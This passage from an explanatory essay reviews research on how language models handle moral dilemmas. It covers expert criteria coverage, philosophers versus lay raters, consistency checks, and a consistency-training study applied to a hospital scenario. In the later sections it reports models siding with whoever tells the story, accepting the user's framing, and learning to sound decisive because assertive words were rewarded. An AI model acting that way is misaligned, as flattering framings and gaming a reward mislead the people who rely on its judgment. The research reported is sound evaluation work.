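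On a sample of 100 dilemmas, the lists from three leading models covered between 83.6 and 89.0 per cent of the experts' criteria, weighted by importance. This is good evidence that the models can list most of the considerations that the experts thought of. It is weaker evidence of skill, because four much smaller models covered between 81.2 and 86.2 per cent. One of them, Llama 3.2 3B, is small enough to run on a phone. Since the measure barely separates it from a leading model, much of the score probably comes from general points that apply to most dilemmas.

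In comparisons of 11 models with the experts, Zhu and Lazar also counted 5,748 criteria that only the models had and 2,542 that only the experts had, a ratio of 2.26 to 1. They had picked 100 dilemmas in which the experts seemed to have the most unique criteria, so the comparison favoured the experts. The table groups the unique criteria by topic and omits some smaller categories.

| Subject of the criterion | Only experts | Only models |
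|---|---|---|
| Consequences, harm or benefit | 917 | 878 |
| Duties, rights or autonomy | 237 | 397 |
| Obligations of a role | 176 | 173 |
| Uncertainty and the limits of one's view | 285 | 829 |
| Practical wisdom or framing | 542 | 2,559 |

The first three rows contain the considerations that bear most directly on what to do. They total 1,330 for the experts and 1,448 for the models, a lead of only 9 per cent for the models. Most of the models' overall advantage comes from the last two rows, which include criteria such as presenting both sides fairly, separating facts from assumptions and suggesting practical steps. Such advice can improve a decision, but much of it would apply to any dilemma. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some of it may not count as a moral consideration.

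The models also wrote more criteria than the experts. In another sample of 100 dilemmas, the experts averaged about 23 criteria per dilemma and GPT-5.4 about 36. GPT-5.4 had the highest ratio of unique points, 4.44 to 1.

Counting considerations gives each one the same value, however much it bears on the decision. In one dilemma, a music journalist has to decide whether to write about a band whose singer faces credible accusations of misconduct. Only GPT-5.4's list mentioned that the journalist's love of the band could bias him and that he should consult an editor. The experts' list included two points that the model missed, that the other band members may be blameless and that another journalist might write the article anyway. Each list lacked something important, and a count can't show whether the experts' two points are worth more than the model's. On this evidence, the models have matched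 the experts' breadth and can usefully extend their lists, but they have not shown better judgment about which considerations should prevail.

Finally, Zhu and Lazar argue that many of the experts' criteria were too narrow. Under the test's own instructions, criteria were supposed to cover points that most good responses would include. GPT-5.4 judged that 44 per cent of the criteria broke this rule and proposed new versions, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. With the new criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. One original criterion required a response to say that refusing medication would leave the therapist without a clear way forward. Under the new version, a response only had to address the practical effects of refusing. Some of the original low scores were therefore due to wording. But the revision also let models decide which of the experts' specific points a good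 answer could leave out, and hospitals pay experts partly for such points.

#### Whether philosophers give better reasons

The case for using experts' criteria is stronger if experts reason better than other people. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) compared professional philosophers, lay people and six language models. Their first experiment left out the philosophers and asked 590 members of the public to compare pairs of responses to 12 published dilemmas. These raters scored every model at least as highly as the lay people on all five aspects of moral reasoning, including identifying what matters and weighing it.

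Published dilemmas usually contain little except the morally important facts, so for the second experiment the researchers wrote 12 new stories that mixed those facts with irrelevant details. Three models now did worse than lay people at spotting the important facts. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the result may not apply to current ones. It still shows why a model that does well on the hospital's tidy summaries might do worse on raw medical notes.

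The philosophers did no better than lay people on any of the five aspects. The researchers had picked the best response from each group for each story, so the result is weak evidence about typical philosophers or typical lay people. Philosophical training may add little to everyday moral reasoning, or the judges, who were again members of the public, may not have recognised what a philosopher would admire in an answer. Philosophers might have preferred their colleagues' answers, but a critic could have put that down to shared training. A study that compares reasons instead of verdicts therefore still has to choose its judges.

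### Training for consistency without experts

Researchers can test a model's consistency without expert verdicts. They can reverse the order of two options, or change a detail that shouldn't matter, and see whether the answer changes. If a question has one right answer and a model gives two different ones, at least one is wrong. So if a model's answer changes on 14 per cent of such dilemmas when researchers swap the options, at least 7 per cent of its answers across both orders are wrong.

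Reducing the inconsistency lowers this minimum, but the true error rate may stay the same or rise. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.8 to both "continuing is right" and "continuing is wrong". Training could make the two add up to 1 by lowering either one to 0.2, and both results are equally consistent. Burns, Ye and colleagues encountered this problem in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They searched inside models for a signal that gives opposite values to a statement and its denial, but consistency alone could not show which value meant "true".

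In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) found a similar gap in practice. They hoped that a model trained to argue well would also judge well. They took 156 dilemmas from classic literature and used a logic program to check that nobody could fulfil both conflicting duties. A small model, Gemma-4 4B, wrote eight arguments at a time from the standpoint of one of five moral theories. The same model then compared every pair of arguments in both orders, and training reinforced the kind of argument that won. The table compares the model's results before and after training, on tests that were not part of the training.

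| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict on an ambiguous dilemma when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gives hedged or indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whichever person in a conflict tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

Training made the model more decisive and less sensitive to the order of the options, but did not improve its judgment. It still sided with the person telling the story in almost half of the conflicts, and it did slightly worse on the fables. The training had strongly rewarded words such as "must" and "should", so the model may partly have learned to sound sure. It also became less consistent when judging other people's arguments. The share of pairs for which it failed to pick the same winner in both orders rose from 33.5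 per cent to 47.3 per cent.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues got an even more consistent model without any training by putting four carefully chosen examples in the prompt. It changed its verdict in only 2.1 per cent of cases and sided with the storyteller less often, in 26.8 per cent, but it accepted the user's framing 29.0 per cent of the time. This is a serious fault in a hospital, because a model could give the same answer whichever option came first but a different one if a doctor described the stroke patient as "already gone".

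These results come from one small model, and a larger one might learn more from the same training. Even without experts, the work still depended on other people's values. The researchers chose the five moral theories, and the model's standard for a good argument came from human writing and feedback. The answer key for the fables also reflects somebody's view of what each story teaches.

A hospital can still use consistency to find errors. If its model gives different scores to two files that differ only in the patient's disability, something may be wrong, but the difference doesn't show which score to change. Raising the disabled patient's score or lowering the other patient's would make the model equally consistent. To choose between them, the hospital would have to ask someone what both patients are owed.
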